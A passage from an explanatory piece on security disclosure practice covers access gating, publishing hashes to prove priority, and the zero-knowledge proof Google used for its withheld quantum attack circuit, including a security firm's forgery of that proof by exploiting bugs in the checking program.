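Gating is most useful early on and when the group with access is small. It can still be worthwhile after a patch if the code is a complicated exploit that models can't yet write. But it can shut out volunteer maintainers, as commercial models' verification schemes can.

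### Fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs

A researcher who withholds a finding may worry that someone else will publish it first and get the credit. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can solve this problem. It is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can work backwards from it to the file or find another file that matches. The researcher publishes the fingerprint now and the file later, and anyone can check that the two match. (If the file is short enough to guess, the researcher should add random characters first, or someone could test guesses against the fingerprint.)

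Publishing a file's fingerprint shows only that the researcher had the file on a certain date, not whether it contains a working exploit. The fingerprint gives defenders no useful information, but it removes one reason to publish in a hurry, since the researcher can already prove when they had the file.

A zero-knowledge proof, like Google's for its quantum attack, can also show that the withheld file passes a stated test. Google wrote a program that ran the secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the resources used. Babbush and Neven wanted to back up their estimates because unfounded claims about attacks can themselves damage confidence in a cryptocurrency. Symbolic Software (2026) called Google's approach reasonable for a disclosure problem "that has no good precedent".

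The proof covers less than Google's announcement does. The test applied to one step of the attack, which the full attack repeats many times. The estimate that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof can't establish.

The proof is also only as reliable as the program that checks it. In April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described how the security firm had exploited mistakes in Google's program to forge a proof of a better circuit than Google's. The forged circuit supposedly needed none of the most resource-intensive operations, while Google's needed at least two million. It also had a fingerprint that matched the file. Google has since fixed the program, and its scientific claims still stand. Google had published the checking program, which let Trail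 of Bits find the mistakes and so made the secret result more trustworthy.

Withholding the circuits hindered defenders unusually little, because they need to move to cryptography that resists quantum attacks and can do so without knowing how the best circuit works. Ordinary software flaws are different because defenders eventually rely on the technical details. Trail of Bits points out that a proof can persuade people to install a patch but can't replace those details. It recommends publishing them about 30 days after the patch, the same delay that Project Zero abandoned in November.

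Gidney, who found the improvement that Google withheld, no longer thinks such proofs are a good way to disclose attacks and would now "just publish openly". Announcing a secret attracts attention, which in a field as small as quantum computing could multiply the number of people working on the problem by 100. As a direct result of Google's paper, one group has already set up a public challenge to find better circuits. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, because nobody has to worry that the search is hopeless. Criminals and governments can also learn from the proof whom to threaten if they want the answer.
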